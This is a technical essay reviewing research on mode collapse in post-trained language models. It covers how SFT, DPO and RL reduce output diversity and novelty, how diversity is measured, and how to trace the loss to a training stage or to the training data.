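Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach the target. Everything derived from the perfect solution describes the target, but actual training can overshoot it or stop well short. No training run makes one answer $10^{43}$ times as probable as another, so the most extreme ratios describe the target rather than what users will see.

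Training can also narrow a model more than the objective requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. By the formula, the two numbers should have kept their starting ratio. In all but one of the runs with the standard objective, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start. Unless the starting model almost never produced a 2, training must have added to the imbalance.

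*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation for the loss of variety. When training simply maximizes reward, each answer gets a push equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the model's average. Suppose a model tells three good jokes 54%, 27% and 9% of the time and a failed joke the other 10%. A good joke earns 1 point and a failed one 0, so the average is 0.9 and each good joke has an advantage of 0.1. The most common joke gets a push of 0.054 and the second 0.027. The first becomes more likely relative to the second although they are equally good, and this then gives it a still larger push.

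Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this rule and describe the growth as exponential. The growth is exponential only while the advantage stays roughly constant. As failed jokes disappear, the average approaches 1, the advantage approaches zero, and the drift slows. A KL penalty also counteracts the drift, but a penalty or similar term isn't always enough in practice. In one test by Sinha and colleagues, four regions of a grid had equally high rewards, and the training included a bonus for spreading out. The ideal solution would have covered all four equally, but a standard algorithm put most of the probability on one.

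Turner and Einhorn's earlier essay, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also blamed the update rule. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding" for 1 point or "party" for 0.5, and repeated updates push the probability of "wedding" towards 1. A commenter replied that the fluctuating reward estimates in the example came from its learning rate, and that the real problem was too little exploration. Without a penalty, always choosing "wedding" is also the correct solution, so the example is better evidence about the objective than about the rule. Turner later concluded from empirical evidence that RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than assumed in the essay.

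Dymetman describes another way for training to miss its target. A real network can't represent every possible set of probabilities, so training may have to settle for one of two imperfect options. In the example with three correct answers, one option is correct 93% of the time and keeps those answers in proportion. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. This second option scores higher on the objective once beta is below about 0.06. The lower the penalty, the more variety can be lost for a small gain in reward.

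DPO can also make both the preferred and the rejected answer less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between them. Suppose training lowers the preferred joke's probability from 1% to 0.5% and the rejected joke's from 1% to 0.05%. The loss improves because the gap has widened, even though both jokes are now rarer. The 1.45 percentage points they lost go to other answers, which no labeler has compared. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research that found this happens in practice, and that pushing down rejected tokens can move probability to tokens the model already favoured. The second effect would make a model's writing more predictable even if labelers had no typicality bias.

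Li and colleagues found a more drastic failure in a related method, which ranks answers by their average log-probability per token. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank responses to driving situations. On unseen examples it picked the best response 99.5% of the time, but when generating its own responses, it repeated the token "textt" in almost every sample. The cause was a shift in the model's internal state that affected preferred and rejected answers almost equally, so it barely changed the loss. Fourteen of the 17 base models they tested collapsed in a similar way, onto a single token or the forms of one word.

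Standard DPO produced a similar internal shift, but its text stayed intact even after three times the usual training. The collapse is therefore a poor explanation for assistants that keep telling the same coffee joke. But it shows that a model can get better at ranking answers while its own writing deteriorates, so developers who monitor only ranking accuracy could miss a loss of variety.

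## Measuring the loss of variety and novelty

A loss of variety can be seen only by comparing many outputs. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on Gwern.net, suggests that this is why the problem persists, since post-training makes the default answer look better. To measure the loss, researchers have to make several choices, each of which can change the result.

### What to compare, and how

Comparing an assistant with its base model shows the effect of all its post-training. Comparing it with its SFT model isolates the effect of later training, including preference optimization. Comparing it with people shows whether its writing is less varied than that of the writers it might replace, but doesn't explain the cause of any difference.

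Comparing a model's variety with that of humans raises two problems. The first is deciding whether a model should resemble one person or a crowd, since someone asked ten times for the best car will probably name the same one each time, while ten people will name several. A crowd makes more sense if millions of people use the same model. The second is that human answers have become hard to collect. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gathered answers from crowdworkers but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

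The number of samples matters because rare answers often take many tries to appear. An answer that a model gives 2% of the time has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples and a 64% chance in fifty. The count of distinct answers therefore tends to grow with the number of samples, so a count from ten samples can't be compared directly with a count from fifty.

Raising the temperature makes answers more varied and eventually incoherent. Running each model at its recommended temperature shows what users get, while running them all at the same temperature isolates the effect of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* used 0.6 for every version of Olmo 3, which probably understates how varied the base model is in normal use, because its recommended setting is 1.0.

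Researchers also need many prompts, because any one of them may be unusual. Even then, comparing only answers to the same prompt misses habits that a model repeats across prompts. For example, Baldo and colleagues' model put "galactic" into almost every story, and only a comparison across prompts would show that the word was unrelated to the request.

### The main measures, tried on five jokes

Suppose a model answers the coffee prompt five times, as in this invented example:

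1. Why did the coffee file a police report? It got mugged.
2. Why did the espresso call the cops? Someone mugged it.
3. My latte phoned the police: it had been mugged.
4. Cold brew is coffee on a gap year.
5. Decaf is coffee that has given up.

The simplest measures count distinct word sequences. The five jokes contain 40 pairs of neighbouring words, 37 of them distinct, for a score of 93%. The first three are the same joke reworded, but they also score 93% (25 of 27) because the measure compares only wording.

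Embedding distance reflects content more closely. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers average the cosine similarity of every pair of answers and subtract the result from 1. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. The three mugging jokes should have similar embeddings. However, embeddings also reflect topic, format and style, so all five coffee jokes will score as somewhat similar.

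Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the chance that two independent answers coincide. If a model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, then

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad N = \frac{1}{C}$$

where $C$ is that chance and $N$ is the number of equally common answers that would produce it. Five answers form ten pairs, and three of those pairs tell the same joke. The estimate of $C$ is therefore 0.3, and $N$ is about 3.3. If only identical wording counted as a match, $C$ would be zero. So the result depends on the rule for deciding that two answers are the same, and a simple yes-or-no rule ignores how different the others are.

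The Vendi score allows for degrees of similarity. It starts from a table of the similarity between every two answers, divided by the number of answers, and calculates

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the table's eigenvalues. The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and equals the number of answers if none resemble each other. If versions of the same joke have a similarity of 1 and different jokes 0, the eigenvalues are just the jokes' shares: 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The score is then 2.6, so the five answers count as about two and a half different ones. If different jokes have a similarity of 0.5 because they are all about coffee, the score falls to 2.1. It can only be as good as the similarities that go into it.

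Another approach uses a classifier to judge whether one answer contradicts another. This suits contested questions, on which two essays may share most of their vocabulary but take opposite sides. It is less suitable for jokes, because the cold brew and decaf jokes differ without contradicting each other. Contradictions can also come from incoherence rather than a range of views. Olmo 3's reasoning version still gave contradictory answers on contested topics after post-training, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* could not establish which of the two they reflected.

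All of these measure diversity. To measure novelty, researchers compare an output with existing text. The Creativity Index, for example, scores an output by how much of it has no long word-for-word match in web text. Lu and colleagues found that it separated film plots written by people (0.72) from those written by language models (0.53). But it barely separated unconventional solutions to practical problems (0.76) from conventional ones (0.75), because it detects new wording rather than new ideas. The latte joke could score well because it puts an old joke in new words. Such measures can also miss creative writing. In Saakyan and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the expressions that expert writers called creative were less unusual than average by a similar measure.

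### How a measure can give the wrong answer

Short texts look diverse because they have fewer chances to repeat a word. This can distort training as well as measurement. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) applied an existing method that trains models to prefer their more varied answers. The stories it selected were on average 50 words shorter than the ones it rejected. When they required the selected and rejected stories to be similar in length, the gap fell to about one word.

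Incoherent text also looks diverse. A base model asked for jokes may give very different responses, none of them a joke. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) left a base version of Llama 2 out of its results because too many of the model's responses contained no valid answer. Quality-filtered diversity deals with this problem by counting only acceptable answers.

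Varied wording can hide a loss of variety in content. On story prompts, a score based on distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the reasoning version. But the stories became more similar in content, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score from 6.9 to about 2.6 out of a possible 16.

Embedding-based measures can also be misleading. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write metaphors as if they were a poet known for startling imagery. One embedding-based measure of diversity more than tripled, but the effective number of different ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The labelling model couldn't classify many of the poetic answers, so the count of ideas is uncertain.

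### Base models and their post-trained versions

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, of which one was Meta's assistant and three came from the open Tulu 3 recipe. They tested each at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

They first asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers per model. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base model's. The base model also gave 7 more often than any other number, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

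West and Potts also tested whether a higher temperature would undo this. They raised it in the 8-billion-parameter models until each one's next-token randomness at least matched the base model's, but the numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's. Much of the added randomness apparently produced invalid outputs.

An even spread of answers can still be quite predictable. When asked for ten numbers at once, three of the 70-billion-parameter post-trained models spread their choices more evenly than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. The base model's lists most often contained three repeats, as random lists of ten do, while the post-trained models' lists most often contained none.

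Predictability hurt the models' performance in games. In one game, the model chose a hiding place, and an opponent with access to its probabilities searched the most likely spot. A perfectly random player would escape about 86% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped 75.5% of the time, while its post-trained versions escaped between 31% and 53% of the time.

These tests measure diversity, since no choice of number or hiding place can be novel. West and Potts's poetry contests come closer to measuring novelty. Three 70-billion-parameter models, one base and two post-trained, each wrote five four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People then compared pairs of poems in separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference.

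The base model wrote the winning poem for originality on all four topics. If the three models had been equally likely to win, the probability of this would be 1 in 81. The base model never won for pleasantness, and won once for preference. Its most original coffee poem begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one post-trained model's five coffee poems used only two different opening lines.

In the contests, a poem's rank for preference had almost no correlation with its rank for originality (−0.08) but some with its rank for pleasantness (0.34). The raters seem to have ignored originality rather than disliked it. A model trained on such preferences could lose originality simply because nothing rewards it. But the contests covered only four topics, and they measured whether poems seemed original to readers, not whether they departed from existing poetry.

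Murthy and colleagues examined whether a model can represent a varied population. In one experiment, models named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, answering twice in the role of each of 150 simulated people. A model that picks colours at random gives varied answers but doesn't represent people with different associations, so the measure compares the variation between one person's two answers with the variation between different people's answers. Real people scored 15.82, and no model scored as high.

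In a second experiment, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of the same thing. For people, the probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians, and for most models it was much lower.

Preference-trained models scored lower on average than their counterparts, by about 0.5 points in the colour test and 8 percentage points in the similarity test. The Gemma models were a partial exception. The drop in the colour test is small compared with the human score. Because the researchers excluded the base Llama model, nearly all the counterparts had instruction training and either less preference training or none. The study is therefore better evidence about preference optimization than about post-training as a whole. All the models had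 7 billion parameters.

Newer open models also give less varied answers after post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* collected 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 across 15 tasks. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished assistants. Like Murthy and colleagues' experiments, this study measured diversity, not novelty.

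### NoveltyBench and the human comparison

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured how many useful alternatives a user gets by asking the same question repeatedly. Of its 1,100 prompts, 100 are the researchers' own and 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each of 20 assistants answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

Two answers count as different if someone who has read one would probably benefit from reading the other. The same story with new character names doesn't count as different. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier's agreement with people on the remaining pairs is reported as 79% in the main text but 71% in the appendix.

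| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The usefulness score counts only answers that differ from earlier ones, weights them by quality, and gives later answers less weight because users may stop asking. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers, but their poor quality put its score below those of much less varied models. The quality ratings come from a reward model, so any bias it has toward familiar answers would affect the score.

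Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written, and their combined answers were more varied than those of most of the leading models. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the answers that the paper prints. When the researchers asked models for a different answer and left the earlier ones visible, variety rose to about the human level. The models could evidently produce alternatives but rarely did so by default. NoveltyBench includes no base models, so its results can't show whether post-training causes this lack of variety.

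Models' outputs are sometimes more varied than people's. Skobelev and colleagues compared the answers of four small instruction-tuned models with people's answers to large social surveys. For three of the models, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. On programming problems, the corresponding ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than people did.

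### The "Artificial Hivemind" result

*Artificial Hivemind* examines whether different models also give similar answers. If they do, a user who switches to another company's assistant won't get much more variety. The researchers built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended questions from real conversations with chatbots. About 58% are requests for creative writing and 15% are for brainstorming. They selected 100 questions and collected 50 answers to each question from each of more than 70 models.

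Within a single model, the average embedding similarity of answers to the same question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models produced the same phrases, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Among the 25 models analysed most closely, the 50 most similar answers to each question came from about eight models on average. If each model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would have come from one model.

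For comparison, answers to different questions had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. The paper describes this range as a guide to the scale, not a proper baseline, because answers to the same question share a topic and format. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated a stricter baseline from 43 of the models. They compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

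The effect is smaller against that baseline but doesn't disappear. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the baseline share. The comparison is rough because the paper's charts seem to count averages over sets of answers, while Schaeffer and colleagues counted individual pairs. The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. If all the models were interchangeable, 50 answers would come from about 22 models, so eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing.

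The paper's best-known example is a plot of 1,250 metaphors about time, which appear to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues took answers from the same 43 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each metaphor compared time to. About 90% used a river and 3% used weaving, so one metaphor was dominant and many others were rare.

They then tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, with 50 answers from each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers about time, which was one of the least varied topics. Across 12 topics, the average similarity within a model was 0.81, close to the original result, so the newer models are still repetitive by this measure. Neither study has human answers, so it is unknown whether the models are more repetitive than people. A group of people might also choose a river very often, because it is among the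 oldest human metaphors for time.

*Artificial Hivemind* also examines how closely models' ratings of answers match people's. For 50 of the questions, the researchers collected 18,750 human ratings of single answers and 12,500 choices between pairs. They compared these with scores from six reward models and four model judges, and with perplexity scores from 56 language models. The models' scores agreed markedly less with the human ratings when raters were divided and when they rated answers about equally.

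Part of this drop would happen with any imperfect rater. When the remaining answers are similar in quality, the real differences between them are small, so rating errors affect the correlation more. Where people disagree, their average rating is also less precise. The finding still matters because preference optimization amplifies score gaps even between answers that people like equally.

### How little of this evidence concerns novelty

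NoveltyBench, *Artificial Hivemind*, the Olmo 3 comparison and Murthy and colleagues' experiments all measure diversity, so they show that models repeat themselves but not whether the repeated answers are familiar. Of the studies that compare base models with post-trained versions, only West and Potts's included people's judgments of originality, in four poetry contests.

Other studies measure novelty by comparing finished assistants with human writers. In a small follow-up, Saakyan and colleagues had expert writers examine five passages by GPT-5 and five by Claude 4.1. The odds that an expert would call an expression creative were about half as high for either model as for *New Yorker* fiction. Tutone and colleagues' readers found AI stories about as novel as stories from a Reddit forum. These results are compatible because the *New Yorker* sets a much higher standard. Neither study included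 base models, so they can't show whether post-training made the writing less novel or the models would have fallen short of the *New Yorker* anyway.

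## Finding the training step and data responsible

Any stage of post-training could make a finished assistant's outputs less varied than its base model's, and one of the first detailed accounts of the problem was wrong about which stage was responsible.

### A wrong diagnosis in 2022

In 2022 a writer known as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?", the model almost always replied that there was no one answer. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while an older base model, davinci, had only a slight preference for 42. If janus changed a sentence in the middle of an answer, the model usually still reached the same ending. The post attributed this behaviour to RLHF, including in its original title.

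Several people then told janus that OpenAI hadn't trained this model with RLHF. Janus had been discussing the model's behaviour with dozens of people for months, and nobody had corrected the assumption that it was trained that way. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI had used SFT on human-written examples and on model outputs with high scores. OpenAI used RLHF for the next version, text-davinci-003.

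A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, ran the number prompts on text-davinci-003 and didn't find the preference for 97. Across four prompts, the base model's choices weren't consistently more random than those of the two trained models. The original post also described a story that text-davinci-002 kept ending with the narrator leaving. In the follow-up, davinci produced the same ending in six of ten tries, although at a low temperature, which makes any model more repetitive. The follow-up suggests that RLHF might do less damage than SFT, because RLHF normally includes a KL penalty and SFT doesn't.

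This evidence doesn't rule out RLHF as the cause either. The four prompts all asked for random numbers, and the test measured only how uncertain each model was about its next token. One commenter objected that stories can vary word by word and still all end the same way. They gave the example of an OpenAI model that was trained to write positive text and steered every story towards a wedding party. The same commenter had found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's. The follow-up also includes contrary evidence from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which showed less spread-out probabilities after RLHF.

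### Comparing one stage with the next

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the first controlled comparison of the stages. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT on human-written summaries and then with RLHF against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each model. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less varied than the SFT model's, as measured by both wording and embedding distance. The models did not differ meaningfully on a third measure, based on contradictions between summaries.

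Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike after RLHF. To test whether the reward model's preferences explained this, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one the same reward model scored highest, without further training. Across different posts, these summaries were at least as varied as the SFT model's on the first two measures. GPT-4 also rated them better than the RLHF model's. So a reward model's preferences don't have to make outputs more alike across prompts, and something about training on its scores adds to the effect. The researchers didn't report how varied the selected summaries of a single post were.

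Strengthening the KL penalty reduced both quality and variety. The formula for a perfectly trained model predicts the opposite, so we can't diagnose real training runs from the formula alone.

Initial tests on a second task, following general instructions, showed no meaningful difference in diversity between the SFT and RLHF models. Kirk and colleagues suspect their tests missed a difference, since the measures suit short outputs and the RLHF model wrote longer answers. Another possible explanation is that some of the variety was lost before the RLHF stage, because the SFT model for this task had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

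In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) distinguished uncertainty about the next token from variety among finished outputs. They found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently, which supports the commenter's objection to relying on token measures. According to a later summary of their work, the loss of variety in creative tasks occurs at the reward step.

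Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reached a similar conclusion about stories. They took 53 writing prompts from Reddit, each with 50 human-written stories, and had models continue the first 20 tokens of each story, because base models without an opening often produced repetitive text or something other than a story. They then compared the training stages of two open models, OLMo and OLMo 2. SFT and DPO both reduced variety, while the final stage, which used verifiable rewards, had little effect.

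DPO lowered recall much more than SFT did. Recall is the share of human stories that fall within the range of the model's stories. Models with full post-training scored higher than base models on precision, the share of their stories that fall within the range of human stories. Their stories were more believable but covered a smaller range. The human openings add some variety, so the test may understate how similar the stories would be with identical prompts.

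Other comparisons attribute the loss of diversity more evenly to the two stages. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the Zephyr models at each stage of training, using ten answers to each of 200 questions. The average number of distinct answers, judged by shared words, fell from 9.28 for the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages reduced it by about the same amount. The paper still calls DPO the primary driver, because the share of questions where all ten answers matched rose from 1.5% (three questions) after SFT to 4% (eight questions) after DPO.

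A cleaner test compares an SFT model with the same model after DPO. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) did this with models based on Llama 3 8B. The correlation between different agents' answers rose from 0.18 with the SFT model to 0.64 with the DPO model. It also rose in the Tulu 3 models, from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. This is strong evidence that DPO can make answers more alike. But the agents answered forecasting questions, which have correct answers, so the result is little evidence about stories or jokes.

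There is equally direct evidence that SFT is responsible. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after SFT, before any preference optimization. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang et al., 2025) found that during SFT on reasoning problems, models became more likely to solve a problem in one try but less likely to solve it at least once in many tries. Later reinforcement learning didn't reverse this. The shift towards predictable text in Nik Khah and Bahreini's Zephyr stories also came at SFT.

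Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) traced how similar different models' answers became in two post-training pipelines. Preference optimization kept making the answers more alike in content. Many differences in form, such as layout and habitual phrasing, became pronounced at SFT, and later stages strengthened some of them and weakened others. Researchers can therefore blame different stages of the same pipeline depending on whether they measure content or style.

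### The same method with different data

The training data matter as well. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks. Two versions went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. The table shows how much each stage changed the embedding distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

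| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Verifiable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

The two versions end up at almost the same level, but a researcher who studied only Think would attribute the loss to SFT, while one who studied only Instruct would also attribute it to DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. Think learned from reasoning traces by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and a model trained on similar examples will give similar answers. Think lost most on contested questions (78%) and questions about common misconceptions (79%), and the researchers argue that two teacher models can't represent the range of views such questions need. Instruct's examples came from more sources, including several GPT models.

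They suggest that DPO then had little variety left to remove from Think's answers. When a model's answers are nearly all alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a pair both resemble its usual answer, so training on the pair changes little. Instruct still gave some unusual answers that DPO could make rarer.

Expressing each loss as a share of the base model's diversity exaggerates this contrast, because a later stage can remove only what earlier ones have left. DPO removed 4 of the 38 points that Think still had, or 11%, and 23 of the 62 that Instruct still had, or 37%. The difference is still large, but much smaller than the gap between 4 and 62, which might lead someone to dismiss DPO's role in Think.

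The comparison is complicated because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model instead of the base model. Diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base level, and Instruct's SFT raised it to 62%. Since the two rounds of SFT changed diversity in opposite directions, these results don't show that SFT in general raises or lowers it.

The DPO data also differed. Instruct's set was larger and added the pairs chosen by a GPT judge. Instruct's larger loss of variety could come from having more left to lose, as Karouzos and colleagues think, or from the judge's preferences. Training each SFT model on each DPO dataset would separate these explanations.

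The researchers also tested whether Think's long reasoning was causing the repetition by making the model skip it and answer directly. Accuracy fell on hard tasks, but variety didn't recover, apart from small increases on a few tasks such as story writing. So the narrowing came from training and not from the reasoning format.

Six other Olmo 3 models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, mostly with verifiable rewards, and kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. This doesn't establish that approval caused the loss in Think and Instruct, because the six models skipped SFT as well as DPO and learned much less. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Little in their training rewarded writing stories differently. Their stories kept nearly all the base model's variety, but a model judge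 preferred them to the base model's only about half the time.

Verifiable rewards can narrow answers in the tasks they target. On the same mathematics problems, this stage reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity, probably because one correct method became dominant. Some of the losses in other tasks also came from removing wrong answers, which is unrelated to taste.

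### Approval at one remove

If a model loses novelty during SFT, optimizing for approval may still be responsible, even though SFT only teaches a model to imitate. The examples may come from a model that another developer trained on approval. If that model tells the mugging joke 98% of the time, a student that imitates it perfectly will do the same, even without a reward model of its own. Developers can also introduce approval by choosing which examples to keep, as OpenAI did when it trained text-davinci-002 on model answers with high scores. The original diagnosis was wrong about the algorithm, but human approval had still influenced the training.

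Imitation can also reduce variety even when approval plays no part. A model trained on one teacher's outputs can pick up that teacher's habits, whatever their origin, and a model trained on examples in one format learns that format. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on text from several models can reduce the loss of variety compared with using fewer sources. This supports the explanation that variety falls because there are too few teachers, but it doesn't rule out inherited effects of approval, since several teachers may share habits that raters reward.

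Separating the two requires a set of teachers that differ only in their exposure to approval. A researcher could start with a model whose SFT examples all came from people, and make a second version by adding preference optimization. Both would answer the same prompts, and their answers would train separate copies of one base model. The following datasets would cover the main possibilities:

| Source of the SFT examples | What it adds |
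|---|---|
| Many people | A baseline with neither a single teacher nor trained-in approval |
| The teacher before preference optimization, answers picked at random | Imitation of a single teacher |
| The same teacher, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 answers | Selection by predicted approval |
| The teacher after preference optimization, answers picked at random | Approval inherited from the teacher's training |

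If the second dataset reduces the variety of the student's answers as much as the fourth, imitating one source is enough to explain the loss. If the third and fourth reduce it more than the second does, the examples have passed on the effect of optimizing for approval. The answers in each dataset should be similar in length and quality, since differences in either may otherwise explain the result. Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human data can make a model's answers more varied, which suggests that the outcome depends on the examples.

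Olmo 3's published SFT models wouldn't be suitable as the teacher trained without preference optimization. They were fine-tuned on examples from finished assistants, so they would already have any effects of optimizing for approval that a model can inherit from such examples.

### Tracing a pattern to documents

Some repeated patterns are specific enough to search for in the training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving four models from different companies plain requests such as "Write a story". Eleven words accounted for much of the sameness, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of them. More than half mentioned a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

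One of the four models belongs to the Olmo 3 family, so Hamilton and Mimno could search its training data. The words were rare in the web text used for the base model. They were more common in the stories in the post-training data, but still appeared in only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories, or just under 4%.

| Stage | Stories in the data | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
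| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The share is higher in the later stages, which fits the idea that preference optimization promoted these stories. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each DPO pair. If the rejected stories contained the words just as often, DPO would not have favoured those words. Without the same figure for rejected stories, the 8% can't count as evidence about approval.

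Hamilton and Mimno say that frequency in the data can't explain why the pattern dominates. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and leaves a small stock of safe material. The overall share may also be misleading. Much of the data is fan fiction and other stories with specific subjects, which may teach a model little about what to write when the request gives no subject. The share among answers to plain requests like "Write a story" would be more informative. A causal test would be to remove the 3,053 stories, retrain the model and check whether the lighthouses disappear.

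These stories also count against the idea that approval simply favours the familiar, because the models converged on names that are rare in published fiction. Elias appears 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories but only 2.7 times in a collection of contemporary novels. Elara, another name common in the models' stories, is almost absent from the collection. Readers may still find a kindly lighthouse keeper a familiar type of character, which word counts can't measure.

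Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, examined names on a larger scale, with 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. Much like Skobelev and colleagues, they measured repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random share a name. Under ordinary prompting, this chance averaged 7.3% across the models, about the same as if every name were drawn from a list of 14 equally likely names.

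The most repeated names varied by model and language, and turning on a model's reasoning mode didn't change them. When the researchers told models to avoid a list of overused names, the models began to repeat other names, and more of those were invented. This suggests that particular documents may determine which name a model repeats, while something more general makes it repeat one. Removing every Elias from the training data might just make a model repeat a different name. Only retraining could confirm this, because banning names in a prompt doesn't change the training data.

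Hamilton and Mimno found where the words occur in one model's data, but they didn't show that those documents caused the pattern. The other three models had no public data to search. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe this work as tracing the pattern to its source documents.

### Diagnosing a particular model

Someone who has a model's checkpoints, the versions saved after each stage, can test the possible causes directly.

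1. **Compare every stage on the same open-ended prompts.** The sampling settings should also be the same. A base model needs an opening or some examples to produce the right kind of text, so its score is only a rough reference. Comparisons between the later stages are more reliable.
2. **Measure content, wording and novelty separately.** Broken answers should go first, and lengths should be similar. Each stage's loss should be reported as a share of the diversity that was left when it began, as well as a share of the base model's.
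3. **If SFT caused a large loss, change the examples.** Retraining on the same prompts with answers from people, from more teachers or from a teacher without preference optimization would show which feature of the data matters.
4. **If DPO caused a large loss, scramble the preferences.** The developer can return to the same SFT model and train on the same pairs, but randomly swap which answer counts as preferred. If variety falls just as much, the labelers' approval isn't responsible. With RLHF, the developer can instead pick the highest-scoring of several SFT answers, as Kirk and colleagues did, to separate the effect of the scores from that of training.
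5. **Look at which answers became more common.** If approval is responsible, they should be the ones with higher predicted approval, even after allowing for how common they were before. If training is just amplifying the model's existing habits, their earlier frequency should predict the change better.
6. **Search the data for specific patterns.** In preference data, this means counting both preferred and rejected answers. The test of a suspected cause is to remove those documents and retrain.

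The developer should repeat each training run with different random seeds, because a chance result in a single run can look like a preference. GX-Chen and colleagues showed this in a test with two equally rewarded numbers.

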